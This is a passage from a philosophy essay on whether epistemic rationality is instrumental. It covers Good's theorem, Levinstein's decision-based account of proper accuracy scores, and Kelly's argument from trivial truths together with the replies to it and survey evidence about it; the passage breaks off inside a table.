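*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise credences, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) does extend it to people who learn nothing for certain, such as someone who half hears a forecast through a wall.

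These assumptions are usually close enough to the truth for everyday choices like the one about the umbrella. The one most likely to cause trouble for an instrumentalist is that beliefs matter only because of the choices they lead to, since people often care directly about what they believe.

### Accuracy as a sum over decisions

Good's theorem is about a single decision that you know you are facing. But people often form beliefs before they know what they will use them for, so an instrumentalist also needs a way to value a credence in advance. Schervish (1989) supplied the mathematics in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, which he wrote to compare forecasters, such as meteorologists. His method covers both the standard accuracy scores and all simple decisions between two options.

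An accuracy score is a penalty that depends on your credence and on whether the claim is true. Under squared error, a common choice, your penalty for a credence of $x$ is $(1-x)^2$ if the claim is true and $x^2$ if it is false. If you are 90% confident of rain, your penalty is 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Not every natural measure of accuracy works. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, considers a draw from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. A sensible person has a credence of one in three in each colour. If we add up the distances between her credences and the truth, her total penalty is 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. Someone with a credence of 0 in every colour has a penalty of only 1, although he is certain to be wrong about one of them.

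A score that avoids this problem is called "proper". Under a proper score, a person always expects her own credence to do at least as well as any other. If she always expects it to do strictly better, the score is strictly proper. Philosophers who think accuracy is good in itself have struggled to explain why only proper scores are acceptable. Levinstein offers an explanation that starts from practical decisions.

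In the umbrella case, you take the umbrella if your credence in rain is above 1/3. If your credence is below 1/3 and it rains, you lose 8 compared with having taken the umbrella, and if it is above 1/3 and the day stays dry, you lose 4 compared with having left it. Your credence affects the outcome only by being above or below 1/3, so 0.4 and 0.99 are equally good for this decision.

Levinstein describes every decision between two options by its cutoff and its stakes. The cutoff $t$ is the credence above which you would act as if the claim were true. The stakes are the sum of the two possible losses, which is 12 in the umbrella case. If you wrongly hold back, you lose a share $1-t$ of the stakes, and if you wrongly go ahead, you lose a share $t$. In the umbrella case $t$ is one third, so these losses are 8 and 4.

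Usually you don't know which decisions you will face. So let $m(t)$ be the weight of decisions with cutoff $t$, which Levinstein defines as how likely you think it is that you will face one, multiplied by the stakes you would expect. Your expected loss from a credence of $x$ is then

$$\int_x^1 (1-t)\,m(t)\,dt \quad \text{if the claim is true,}$$

$$\int_0^x t\,m(t)\,dt \quad \text{if the claim is false.}$$

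You wrongly hold back when the claim is true and the decision's cutoff is above your credence, and you wrongly act when the claim is false and the cutoff is below your credence. The integral adds up the losses from these mistakes over all the decisions you might face.

Every such pair of losses is a proper score, and a more general version of the method yields every proper score worth considering. If $m(t)$ is 2 for every cutoff, the integrals are $(1-x)^2$ and $x^2$, the losses for squared error. So someone who uses squared error values her credence as if she expected to face every cutoff equally often with the same stakes.

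Few people face decisions that depend on every difference in their credences. Levinstein observes that it matters a good deal whether he thinks his house has a 0.01 or a 0.0001 chance of burning down this year, because it affects how much he will pay for insurance. But it makes practically no difference whether he thinks the chance is one in a million or one in ten million. For rain, he mostly needs to know whether his credence is above or below about a half, and he doubts that any of his choices will depend on whether it is above 0.95.

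Suppose a hiker will turn back if she thinks a storm is likely enough. How likely it must be depends on how dangerous the path is, which she doesn't yet know, but she would turn back on any path if the chance were above a half. Then $m(t)$ is 0 for every cutoff above 0.5. Suppose it is 2 for every cutoff below that. A credence of 0.6 in a storm gives her a loss of 0 if the storm comes and 0.25 if it doesn't, and so does a credence of 0.9. Under squared error, a credence of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.16 if the storm comes and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a credence of 0.9 has penalties of 0.01 and 0.81. Her evidence may strongly support 0.9, but having that credence rather than 0.6 would not change her decision.

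The decisions a person expects to face also determine which evidence she should look for. Levinstein imagines a fan who thinks her team has an even chance of winning tonight. She can find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can take a one in five chance of learning the result. Finding out about the pitcher gives her a lower expected squared error, 0.1875 instead of 0.2. On the logarithmic score, which gives more weight to cutoffs near 0 and 1, the chance of learning the result is slightly better. Some evidence is better than other evidence on any strictly proper score, as a poll of 5,000 voters is better than an equally well-designed poll of 50.

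The connection between accuracy and choice also holds for decisions with more than two options. According to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), every decision problem corresponds to a convex (never downward-bending) graph of expected utility against belief, and every such graph corresponds to some decision problem.

### What an instrumentalist can take from this

Suppose that a person's beliefs affect her life only through her choices, and that her evidence makes the chance of rain 0.3. Because the score is proper, no other credence has a higher expected payoff for her, judged by that probability, whatever she wants. This holds for each claim separately and doesn't depend on the benefits of good thinking in general. Selim Berker's shopper, who gains a unit of happiness from believing that his toaster is the best in town, isn't a counterexample, because the belief makes him happy directly,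 not through his choices.

The result depends on judging her credence by what her evidence supports. Good's theorem, by contrast, starts from whatever credences a person already has. Someone might be convinced that her horoscope is right about rain 80% of the time, when it is unrelated to the weather. She will calculate that consulting it raises her expected utility from 7 to 8.36. If the horoscope predicts rain on 38% of days, she will average about 6.85, which is worse than always leaving the umbrella at home. An instrumentalist can say that she would do better to follow the evidence about horoscopes. But that claim is about horoscopes and the weather, as Kornblith's view would lead us to expect, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

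Even when the evidence determines the expected value of each credence, the credence it supports may do no better than others. Suppose a reliable biography makes it 95% likely that the philosopher was left-handed. A credence of 0.95 will serve you better than one of 0.5 only if you might face a decision with a cutoff between them. Levinstein points out that if you allow some chance, however small, of facing a decision at every possible cutoff, the score measuring a credence's practical value becomes strictly proper, and 0.95 does best. But the advantage may be extremely small, and the effort of attending to the matter could outweigh it. He notes that a bet on rain is much more likely than a bet on whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd.

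If you are certain that nothing you do will ever depend on the philosopher's handedness, $m(t)$ is 0 at every cutoff, and credences of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 all have an expected loss of 0. Your goals then give you no reason to avoid believing what the biography supports, but they also give you no more reason to believe that he was left-handed than that he was right-handed, even after you have read the biography.

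## Do we have reason to believe truths that none of our goals depend on?

Someone who reads in a reliable biography that a long-dead philosopher was left-handed may have no goal that depends on it. Thomas Kelly thinks she still has a strong reason to believe it. In *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), he argues that instrumentalism is false because it can't account for reasons like hers.

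### Kelly's argument

Kelly argues against the thesis that epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality, namely taking the means to cognitive goals such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Selim Berker's seminar handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) reconstructs Kelly's argument, which starts from how people ordinarily treat evidence. When you give a friend reasons to believe something, you cite the evidence without first asking what she wants, and you don't first ask what you want when working out what to believe yourself. So we seem to treat epistemic reasons as categorical.

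An instrumentalist can answer that we don't ask about people's goals because everyone, or almost everyone, has the relevant one. Kant similarly thought that advice about happiness is hypothetical, but that we state it without an "if" because everyone wants to be happy.

Kelly's main objection blocks this answer. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If instrumentalism is true, a person has an epistemic reason to believe something only if having a true belief about it would serve some goal of hers.
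2. For each person, there are many claims about which a true belief would serve none of her goals.
3. If she comes to have strong evidence for one of these claims, she has a strong epistemic reason to believe it.
4. So instrumentalism is false.

Kelly supports the second premise with examples from his own life. He doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, or whether a particular street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. He says he doesn't prefer having a true belief about Russell's handedness to having no belief, or even to having a false one. He also says he has no goal, "cognitive or otherwise", that a true belief on such a subject would help him achieve.

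Suppose he then stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed. Kelly thinks he now has strong reasons to believe it, and that these are the same reasons he would have if he had collected the evidence because he wanted to know.

Kelly also gives the example of a film that he hasn't seen and whose ending he doesn't want to know. If someone blurts out the ending, he thinks he has strong epistemic reasons to believe it, even though believing it would frustrate one of his goals. In the Russell example, by contrast, he is indifferent to the truth. An instrumentalist might reply that Kelly does want the truth about the film, but that his desire to enjoy it is stronger. Berker thinks this reply may work for the film but not for the trivial truths, because no competing goal outweighs a wish for the truth about Humphrey's siblings.

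Not every instrumentalist has to accept the first premise. In *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, Müller and Díaz (2025) note that someone could claim that goals are enough to create reasons for belief without claiming that only goals do. An instrumentalist who took this view would avoid the argument, but would still need to explain where Kelly's reason to believe that Russell was left-handed comes from.

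### The same evidence, different goals

Suppose a biographer has spent years trying to find out which hand Russell wrote with. She and Kelly are shown the same photographs of him at his desk. Kelly holds that two people with the same evidence have the same epistemic reasons, even if their goals differ. If reasons for belief came from goals, the biographer would have a strong reason to believe Russell was left-handed, and Kelly, who has no such goal, would have none.

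He also argues that people can't get rid of reasons for belief by not caring about a subject, as they often can with reasons for action. The student in the lecture has no reason to raise her hand once she loses interest in her question. But if the detective gets bored with the murder case, she still has reason to believe that the butler did it, because his fingerprints are still on the weapon.

These points show what rejecting the third premise involves. An instrumentalist who thinks Kelly has no reason to believe that Russell was left-handed has to say that people can lose a reason for belief by losing interest in the subject. But the points don't independently support the premise, since someone who rejects it can reject them too.

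Cases of indifference also have to be constructed carefully. Berker discusses an example from Stephen Grimm in which you decide on a whim to count the specks of dust on your desk, do it carelessly, and conclude that there are eighteen. Your belief seems unjustified, even though nothing depends on it. But an instrumentalist could say that you became interested in the number when you started counting. Berker suggests using beliefs that people form automatically. Kelly's example avoids the problem similarly, because he comes across the evidence about Russell without looking for it.

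### Having a goal and having a reason to have it

Berker also thinks that Kelly conflates instrumental rationality with what Berker calls instrumental reason. Suppose you intend to ask a question and believe that you have to raise your hand to do it, but don't intend to raise your hand. You are failing to be instrumentally rational, because your intentions don't fit together. Suppose instead that you have conclusive reason to ask the question and really do have to raise your hand, but you don't raise it. You are then going against instrumental reason, whatever you intend or believe.

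Instrumental rationality, in this narrow sense, is about which intentions to form. Beliefs aren't intentions, so it is hard to see how believing that Russell was left-handed could be an example of it. Instrumentalists therefore seem to do better to make their claim about instrumental reasons instead.

But Berker adds that philosophers now commonly think instrumental reasons come from having a reason to pursue a goal, not merely from having the goal. On this view, Kelly's lack of interest in Russell doesn't show that he has no instrumental reason to believe the truth about him, because he may still have a reason to be interested. It is easy to believe that someone has no reason to be interested in the streets of Bakersfield, but some instrumentalists reply to Kelly by appealing to goals that people ought to have.

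### Looking for evidence and believing it

Kelly agrees that people's goals affect which evidence they have reason to look for. He has no reason to go to a library to find out whether Russell was left-handed, though he might if he were writing Russell's biography. Good's theorem gives the same result, because the answer wouldn't change any of his choices. But Kelly denies that reasons to believe depend on goals in the same way once a person has the evidence. If he came across strong evidence by accident that Russell was left-handed, he could have a strong reason to believe it, even though he had no reason to find out.

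He uses this distinction against David Papineau. In the first half of Papineau and Tanney (1999), *Normativity and Judgement*, Papineau argues that every norm about what to believe comes from the moral or personal value of having true beliefs. Papineau mainly opposes philosophers who think that norms of judgement are part of what gives beliefs their content. On their view, he says, everyone has some reason to seek the truth, even if other reasons outweigh it.

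Papineau doubts this because of cases like these. An elderly man realises that he is likely to be upset if he learns his real chance of developing cancer, so he avoids any evidence that might undermine his belief that the chance is low. An adolescent learns that people with an inflated view of themselves are generally happier and more successful, so he looks for evidence that will make him think too well of himself. Neither wants the truth, and Papineau sees no obvious moral duty that they are violating. He thinks their strategies are "entirely sensible".

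Papineau considers Kornblith's reply that true beliefs help people satisfy whatever desires they have. He accepts this for beliefs that affect what people do. But if the elderly man can't do anything about cancer, his belief about his chances is unlikely to affect his actions, so its truth won't help him get what he wants. Papineau also doubts that morality always requires true beliefs. He asks whether it matters morally if musicologists are wrong about who played the drums on Elvis's first session at Sun Records.

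Kelly can agree with much of this. The people in both examples control what evidence they get, and he doesn't claim that people always have reason to get more. But suppose that the elderly man opens a letter by mistake and reads that his chance of developing cancer is high. He would rather not believe it, and believing it will do him no good, but he still seems to have a strong reason to believe it. Papineau goes on from his examples to ask why either person should be "in any sense obliged to comport their beliefs to the evidence". But we can accept that people are free to avoid evidence without accepting that they are free to ignore evidence they already have.

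Papineau says in a footnote that his examples involve avoiding or pursuing evidence, not refusing to fit one's beliefs to evidence one already has. He doubts that such refusal is psychologically possible. If he is right, he can't give an example of someone who sensibly refuses. But Kelly's side would have a difficulty too, because it is hard to see what authority a norm has over people who can't break it. People do seem able to resist evidence to some extent, though. A patient may go on doubting a diagnosis after seeing clear test results, and we can ask whether he has reason to accept it.

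The examples also involve evidence the two people already have. The elderly man expects the truth about his chances to upset him, which suggests he already has some evidence that they are worse than he believes. If the adolescent remembers that he chose his evidence because it was flattering, that fact is part of his evidence and weakens the support for his high opinion of himself. So even if they are right not to look for more evidence, both may already be epistemically irrational.

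Simion says that she and Kornblith both think a belief's justification can also depend on evidence the person ought to have gathered but didn't. For example, a surgeon who hasn't read a patient's notes may be unjustified in thinking that an operation is safe, even if everything she has read supports it. If her goals help explain why she should have read the notes, then goals make some difference to which beliefs are justified. But this doesn't help with Kelly's example, because Kelly had no duty to investigate Russell's handedness and the evidence he found was good.

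### Does strong evidence always give a reason?

Instrumentalists can also reject the third premise. As Brössel and colleagues report, Adam Leite (2007) suggested separating what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. The photographs would then give anyone who sees them evidence that Russell was left-handed, but whether a person ought to believe it could still depend on that person's goals.

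Kelly defended his argument in *Evidence and Normativity* (2007). According to Brössel and colleagues, he replied that evidence is itself a normative notion, so "there is no gap" between having evidence that something is true and having reasons to think it true.

This seems right about how people use the word "evidence". But an instrumentalist can describe the case without that word, by saying that what Kelly has seen makes it very probable that Russell was left-handed. She can then ask why this gives Kelly a reason to believe it if he doesn't care whether Russell was left-handed. Kornblith made a similar point about the word "justified".

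She also needs to explain why Kelly seems to have a reason, and Papineau suggests an explanation. He imagines a man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden. We would think this a complete waste of time, but we wouldn't deny that he knows how many there are or that his belief is justified. Papineau infers that when we call a belief "justified" or "knowledge", we consider only how reliably the person's method leads to truth, and ignore how important the truth is and how much time and effort it took to find.

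If so, our reaction to Kelly's example might show only that believing that Russell was left-handed meets this standard. That reaction would then be like the judgement that Jeff, the blackjack player who is trying to lose, made a good bet.

Ernest Sosa also thinks that we can assess beliefs by how well they promote truth without deciding whether truth is worth pursuing. Grimm objects, in a passage that Berker discusses, that when we call people's beliefs unjustified, we criticise them and don't merely grade their skill. If I accept that one of my beliefs is unjustified, I seem to have a reason to do something about it. So the dispute is partly about whether "you ought to believe that Russell was left-handed" has any more authority over an indifferent person than "you ought to double" has over Jeff.

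Papineau thinks we have no reason to believe such truths unless some moral or personal value is at stake, and he finds it hard to see why he should be moved by a norm that is neither moral nor personal. He admits that opponents can repeat that epistemic norms are of a special kind. He held much the same view in *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013). Buckley, in *Against Evidential Minimalism*, also denies that strong evidence always gives a person a reason to believe when certain minimal conditions are met.

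Another difficulty concerns what Kelly's premise requires. In *The Game of Belief*, Maguire and Woods observe that a correct belief about how often the letter "e" occurs in their article would be useless. If beliefs take up storage space, as Gilbert Harman suggested, we have at least one reason not to have such beliefs. Most people can also see enough at any moment to support countless trivial beliefs, such as how many tiles are on a wall, and nobody thinks they should form them all.

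Kelly can accept this, because having a reason to believe something does not entail that one ought to form the belief. His premise is most plausible when someone is already considering the matter. If you are wondering whether Russell was left-handed, clear photographs of him writing with his left hand seem to give you a reason to believe that he was.

### What do non-philosophers think?

Kelly's argument depends on readers agreeing with him about his examples. Müller and Díaz ran two online surveys of American adults to test whether people outside philosophy agree. Kelly and Kornblith were among those who gave feedback on the questionnaire.

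Each participant read one of three stories. In the first, Nancy has no desire to know Delaware's official beverage, but a very reliable friend grabs her by the shoulders and tells her it is milk. In the second, Francine walks past a sign saying that the Wagner family gave the city a tree. In the third, Romy overhears two strangers settle a bet about the 323rd entry in the Wichita phone directory, which turns out to be the philosopher Alfred Jules Ayer.

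Participants then answered four true-or-false questions to check whether they saw the story as Kelly would. The table shows how many participants gave each answer that Kelly would reject.

| Answer that departs from Kelly's description | Study 1 (189 people) | Study 2 (301 people) |
|---|---|---|
| She is interested in finding out the truth | 13 | 20 |
| She prefers true beliefs to false ones on the subject | 69 | 106 |
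| She has other goals that true beliefs would promote | 24 | 61 |
| She doesn't have reliable information | 50 | 65 |
| At least one of these | 109 | 174 |

About 58% of participants in each study gave at least one of these answers. The most common answer, chosen by more than a third, was that the character prefers true beliefs to false ones. Müller and Díaz suggest that participants may have found the cases complicated, may not have thought hard about them, or may think everyone prefers true beliefs.

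But the stories say only that Nancy and Romy have no desire to know the fact, and that Francine has no interest in learning it. Someone may not want to know Delaware's official beverage and still prefer that any belief she has about it be true. Kelly explicitly says that he lacks this preference too. So the participants who attributed it to Nancy didn't contradict her story. Their answers suggest that people don't naturally imagine indifference as complete as Kelly's, but they aren't evidence about whether he is right about himself.

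Müller and Díaz worried that the wording of these questions had caused some of the disagreement in the first study, and they write that they changed it for the second. But the questions they print are the same in both, so the second study doesn't settle whether the wording was partly responsible.

### Ought Nancy to believe it?

Participants also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Among those who accepted all four parts of Kelly's description, the average rating for "she ought to believe it" was 5.44 in the first study and 5.64 in the second, well above the midpoint of 4. So people who accepted that the character had reliable information and that a true belief would serve none of her goals still tended to agree with Kelly that she ought to have the belief.

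Those averages come from 80 people in the first study and 127 in the second. In an earlier draft, Müller and Díaz left out everyone who gave any unexpected answer. A reviewer suggested keeping those who thought the character had other goals, since they might be the people who favour instrumentalism. Including them gave samples of 88 and 152, with averages of 5.50 and 5.63.

The published paper uses figures from both sets of samples. Müller and Díaz also write that 174 people in the second study failed at least one of the three remaining questions, but 174 is the number who failed at least one of the original four. If 152 of the 301 people remained, the number should be 149. These errors barely affect the averages, and Müller and Díaz report that changing the sample didn't affect which results were statistically significant. The smaller samples test Kelly's third premise better, because everyone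 in them accepted that the character had no relevant goal.

In the first study, people agreed even more strongly that it was appropriate for the character to have the belief (6.00) and that she had reasons to have it (6.19). This seems to favour Kelly, whose premise is about reasons. But Müller and Díaz warn that "reason" is ambiguous and that participants may have meant that something would explain her belief, such as the fact that her friend told her.

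### Why do people think so?

Müller and Díaz also examined which theory best explains these judgements. They wrote a statement for intrinsicalism and for each of several replies to Kelly, and checked whether people who agreed with each statement also tended to agree that the character ought to believe the fact. The second column under each study gives this correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These figures come from the larger samples.

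| Statement, in brief | Study 1: average rating | Study 1: correlation with "ought" | Study 2: average rating | Study 2: correlation with "ought" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She should prefer to believe in line with the information | 4.99 | 0.55 | 4.70 | 0.39 |
| She ought to do so whatever anyone prefers | 4.39 | 0.38 | 4.82 | 0.27 |
| Her community values trust, or believing in line with the information | 5.69 | 0.37 | 4.05 | 0.14 |
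| Not doing so can lead her to make bad decisions | 4.32 | 0.05 | not asked | not asked |
| Not doing so can lead to other false beliefs | 3.93 | 0.13 | not asked | not asked |

When they considered all the statements together, only the first predicted whether people thought the character ought to have the belief. Among people whose other answers were the same, those who rated it one point higher tended to rate "ought" 0.40 points higher in the first study and 0.33 points higher in the second. Together, the statements accounted for a third of the variation in the "ought" ratings in the first study and 16% in the second.

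Müller and Díaz conclude that people sympathise with the view that reasons for belief depend on the goals a person should have. In their interpretation, participants thought the character had practical reasons to find out the fact, even though she wasn't interested in it.

This seems to go beyond the data. The statement in the first study was that Nancy should "for whatever reason" prefer to believe in line with the available information, and in the second that she should develop this preference. Neither statement mentions practical reasons or seeking information. Nancy already has the information when her friend tells her about the milk, so someone could agree that she should believe in line with it while thinking that she had no reason to look for it. Kelly's distinction between gathering evidence and believing on the basis of it applies here too.

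An intrinsicalist could also agree that Nancy should prefer to follow the evidence, because intrinsicalists think everyone ought to follow it whatever their goals. Müller and Díaz reply that participants agreed less with the intrinsicalist statement than with the instrumentalist one, but this was true only in the first study. In the second, the intrinsicalist statement had a slightly higher average rating, 4.82 against 4.70. Ratings of the two statements were also moderately correlated, at about 0.5 in both studies. So the results don't show that people prefer an instrumentalist explanation.

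A correlation would be weak evidence for any of these explanations. People who think Nancy ought to believe her friend will probably also agree that she should prefer to believe in line with her information, because the two statements are so similar, so their agreement wouldn't show that they accept the first because they accept the second. Researchers could learn more by varying the story, for example by giving Nancy a practical use for the fact in only one version, and seeing whether the ratings change.

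The surveys suggest that Kelly's verdict isn't limited to philosophers who already hold a theory. They can't show whether the verdict is correct, since most people could be wrong about what gives us reasons. They also can't show what participants meant by "ought". Someone who agrees that Nancy ought to believe that Delaware's official beverage is milk might mean that the evidence gives her a reason whatever her goals are, or only that this is the right answer given what she has heard. Papineau could accept the second reading.

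Müller and Díaz didn't test spoiler cases such as the film ending. In those cases the instrumentalist has to explain both where a reason to believe could come from and why the person's goal of not knowing doesn't give them a reason not to believe.

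## Does every believer already have the goal of truth?

Kelly's argument assumes that a true belief about which hand Russell wrote with would serve none of Kelly's goals. An instrumentalist can reply that it would serve his goal of truth. He might have this goal because everyone wants the truth, or because anyone who has beliefs is already aiming at it. Other instrumentalists think we can measure people's beliefs against the goal of truth whether or not they share it.

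### Do people want truth as such?

Foley's goal of now believing truths and now not believing falsehoods covers every subject. If everyone has this goal, there are no cases of indifference, because believing that Russell was left-handed gives Kelly one more true belief. Foley later allowed other versions of the goal. Bondy (2012) reports in *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality* that by 1993 Foley counted any goal as purely epistemic if it concerned only how accurate and comprehensive a person's current beliefs are. Someone who wants comprehensive beliefs gains from learning any fact, however trivial.

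Harman and Kelly doubt that people have the general goal of believing whatever is true. They think people want answers to particular questions, or news of some importance. I may want to know whether it will rain, and I may open a newspaper with no question in mind, hoping to learn something that matters. But I can do both without having the general goal. People also routinely pass up truths they could easily learn. A patient in a dentist's waiting room could count the ceiling tiles, but he probably won't, even if he has nothing better to do.

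The patient's behaviour doesn't prove that he has no desire for the truth, because counting tiles takes some effort and he may want the truth only slightly. But a slight desire wouldn't help the instrumentalist much, because a reason that came from it would presumably be slight too. Clear photographs of Russell writing with his left hand seem to give Kelly a strong reason to believe that Russell was left-handed.

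Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Values*, asks why we should think that people want truth for its own sake, and finds a clue in Carl Hempel's appeal to natural curiosity. He quotes Goldman's example of the dinosaurs' extinction, which fascinates people even though knowing its cause would not materially affect their lives. This shows that people want some useless truths. But they want this one because the question interests them, and Kelly chose questions that don't interest him.

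Sosa's weaker claim, that we would rather any belief we hold were true, is easier to accept. Nancy may have no desire to know Delaware's official beverage and still prefer not to be wrong about it.

Kelly says he lacks even this preference, but if he had it, he could satisfy it by having no belief about Russell's handedness, since he would then have no false belief about it. If his evidence makes it 95% likely that Russell was left-handed, he runs a 5% risk of error by believing it and no risk by having no opinion. So the preference would give him a reason not to believe that Russell was right-handed, but no reason to believe that he was left-handed. Taken alone, it would slightly favour having no opinion.

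Foley also has his own reason not to rest his theory on what people want. Bondy reports that Foley proposed a general test in 2008, under which an action is rational if it is epistemically rational for the person to believe that it would do an acceptably good job of satisfying her goals. So the student in the lecture is rational to raise her hand only if it is epistemically rational for her to believe that this will help her ask her question. If epistemic rationality required a desire for accurate and comprehensive beliefs, a student without that desire couldn't rationally raise her hand. Foley suggests that people who don't want to achieve the epistemic goal may still be committed to it in some way. This would extend his theory to Kelly, but only if Foley can explain how people become committed to a goal they don't have.

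### Does belief itself aim at truth?

Bernard Williams, David Velleman and Ralph Wedgwood have defended versions of the idea that belief by its nature aims at truth. If it does, perhaps Kelly acquires the goal of believing the truth about Russell just by having a belief about him, and the instrumentalist needn't look for a separate desire.

Kelly replies that the function of a heart is to pump blood, but that doesn't make pumping blood a goal of the person whose heart it is. A small child who has never heard of blood has a heart with the same function. Similarly, beliefs might have the function of being true even if the people who hold them don't have truth as a goal.

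Bondy gives two further reasons not to base epistemic rationality on the functions of our minds. First, a function gives nobody a reason to do anything unless fulfilling it is good for some independent reason. A man who has a vasectomy stops part of his body from performing its function, but that alone doesn't show he acted against any reason. Second, the function of an organ depends on how natural selection shaped it, and our minds may not have the history that would make truth their function, so anyone who bases epistemic rationality on functions has to be open to the conclusion that no belief is rational or irrational.

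The best answer to Kelly is that people form many of their beliefs by thinking, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever its owner thinks. Suppose Kelly asks himself whether Russell was left-handed. He will look at the photographs, and he may check whether someone printed them back to front. He won't consider whether the belief would be pleasant, because that has nothing to do with his question. Nishi Shah and Velleman have argued that when people ask whether to believe something, they end up asking whether it is true. So truth seems to be the goal of the person doing the thinking, and not merely a function of some part of her.

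Steglich-Petersen builds his instrumentalism on aims of this kind. Côté-Bouchard quotes his rule that a person ought to ensure that, if she believes something with the aim of forming a true belief about it, she bases her belief on adequate evidence. A person can comply with this rule either by using adequate evidence or by not having the aim.

This works well for someone who is wondering about Russell, but not for someone who isn't. If someone blurts out the ending of the film that Kelly hasn't seen, Kelly will probably believe it automatically. He isn't pursuing the truth, yet his belief seems rational.

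Even for someone who is wondering, the instrumentalist has to show that the aim explains the reasons. An opponent can say that Kelly looks at the photographs because they already give him reasons, and that ignoring them would be a mistake.

This disagreement corresponds to two ways of understanding the claim that belief aims at truth. According to Viedge's *Aiming at Rationality* (2014), these two dominate the literature. Steglich-Petersen is a leading defender of the teleological view, on which the aim is a goal. Shah is a leading defender of the normative view, on which truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Intrinsicalists can accept the normative view.

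*Truth and the Aim of Belief* describes an even weaker sense in which belief aims at truth. The claim then means only that people believe things that can be true or false, and that to believe something is to believe that it is true. Everyone can agree with this without agreeing that believers have truth as a goal.

### Goals that a person need not have

We can call a chess move a good way to lose without supposing that anyone wants to lose, and perhaps we can likewise call a belief a good way to have the truth without supposing that the believer wants it. Kelly considers this proposal and replies that only the goals a person actually has affect what is instrumentally rational for that person.

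Brössel and colleagues answer that an instrumental reason exists whenever something is a means to some goal, but it is a "de facto" reason for a person only if she has that goal. For example, a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket exists if buying it would maximise your expected financial gain, and it is a de facto reason for you if you want to maximise that gain. They imagine a good man whose goals are best served by giving his money away in a way that will never profit him. He isn't financially rational, but nobody would conclude from this that financial rationality has nothing to do with means and ends.

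Similarly, they would say that Kelly's photographs give him an epistemic reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, because believing it is likely to give him a true belief on the subject. It isn't a de facto reason for him, because he doesn't want a true belief about that.

Some instrumentalists use mathematical results to show that following the evidence is a means to accuracy. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that Russell was left-handed and 0.5 that he wasn't. This breaks the laws of probability, because the two credences should add up to 1. Her total squared error is 0.34 if he was left-handed and 0.74 if he wasn't. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be 0.32 or 0.72, which is more accurate either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved that, given certain assumptions about how to measure accuracy, if credences break the laws of probability, there are always others that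 are more accurate whatever the facts are, and if credences obey those laws, there never are.

Her credences are also a bad means of making money. She would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if Russell was left-handed, and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar if he wasn't. She would spend $1.20 to get back exactly one dollar. Both results hold whether or not she cares about accuracy or money.

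Brössel and colleagues define what a person's evidence supports in terms of the credences she would rationally have given that evidence. They conclude that if obeying the laws of probability is a means to accuracy, so is following the evidence. But someone can obey those laws and still treat photographs of Russell writing with his left hand as evidence that he was right-handed, as long as her other credences fit. So the argument shows that she needs consistent credences to be accurate, but not that she should draw the ordinary conclusion from the photographs.

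The proposal also makes reasons very easy to have. If a reason can exist relative to a goal that a person doesn't have, then the photographs also give Kelly a reason to believe that Russell was right-handed, relative to the goal of believing something false. Brössel and colleagues accept that there is a kind of rationality for every combination of goals. They single out truth because they think it is the default goal of believing, as it is of asserting. We assume that people aim at the truth unless we have some indication otherwise, although people sometimes assert things to comfort others, and a grieving mother may try to believe that her son was a good person to comfort herself.

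Brössel and colleagues think this default explains why it sounds paradoxical to say that you have overwhelming evidence for something but no reason to think it true. Kelly instead explains the oddness by claiming that evidence always gives people reasons. We can compare these explanations using a case where the default clearly doesn't apply. Suppose I say that Kelly has overwhelming evidence that Russell was left-handed, but no reason to think so, because he doesn't care whether Russell was. This still sounds odd to me. Brössel and colleagues could reply that "reason to think" is short for "reason to think, given the goal of truth", whatever Kelly wants.

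That reply would make much of the dispute verbal, because everyone could agree that Kelly has a "reason to think" that Russell was left-handed. They would still disagree about whether he ought to believe it. Kelly thinks the evidence bears on this regardless of his goals, whereas Brössel and colleagues think a hypothetical norm doesn't prescribe anything to someone who lacks the relevant goal.

They apply the same view to people who would be better off without the truth. They imagine a man who comes to believe, on strong evidence, that his wife is unfaithful, and becomes depressed. If therapy could make him repress the belief but not the evidence, they say he would be epistemically irrational but de facto rational. This view agrees with Kelly about which beliefs are epistemically rational but gives up the claim that everyone has a reason to have them.

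### Which instrumentalists does the objection reach?

Côté-Bouchard thinks philosophers conflate two claims, and he points out that a case like Nancy's raises a separate objection to each. He calls the claim about what epistemic norms require "norm-instrumentalism" and the claim about why people have reason to comply with them "source-instrumentalism".

Norm-instrumentalists hold that an epistemic norm applies to people only if they have an epistemic goal, just as some laws apply only to adults. If Nancy has no goal of finding out Delaware's official beverage, the norm doesn't apply to her, so norm-instrumentalists can't say that it is epistemically rational for her to believe her friend. The objection to source-instrumentalism is that Nancy seems to have a genuine reason to believe him, or at least not to believe that he is wrong, even if doing so serves none of her goals.

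Matthew Lockard distinguishes intellectualist from pragmatist instrumentalism. If Nancy doesn't want the truth about Delaware, an intellectualist has nothing else to appeal to, while a pragmatist can look for a reason among her other goals. But Côté-Bouchard argues that only a source-instrumentalist can use the pragmatist's reply. If believing her friend would please him, Nancy may have a practical reason to believe him. But pleasing a friend isn't an epistemic goal, so it doesn't help a norm-instrumentalist explain why her belief is epistemically rational.

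He makes the same point about a reply that Lockard compares to rule utilitarianism. On this view, Nancy should follow epistemic norms because doing so generally serves her goals, even if it doesn't in this case. The general benefit might give her a reason to follow them, but not an epistemic goal concerning Delaware.

The table applies these versions to Nancy, assuming that she has no goal of finding out the truth about Delaware's official beverage.

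| Version of instrumentalism | Is her belief epistemically rational? | Does she have a reason to have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational beliefs serve the epistemic goals a person actually has | No | Left open |
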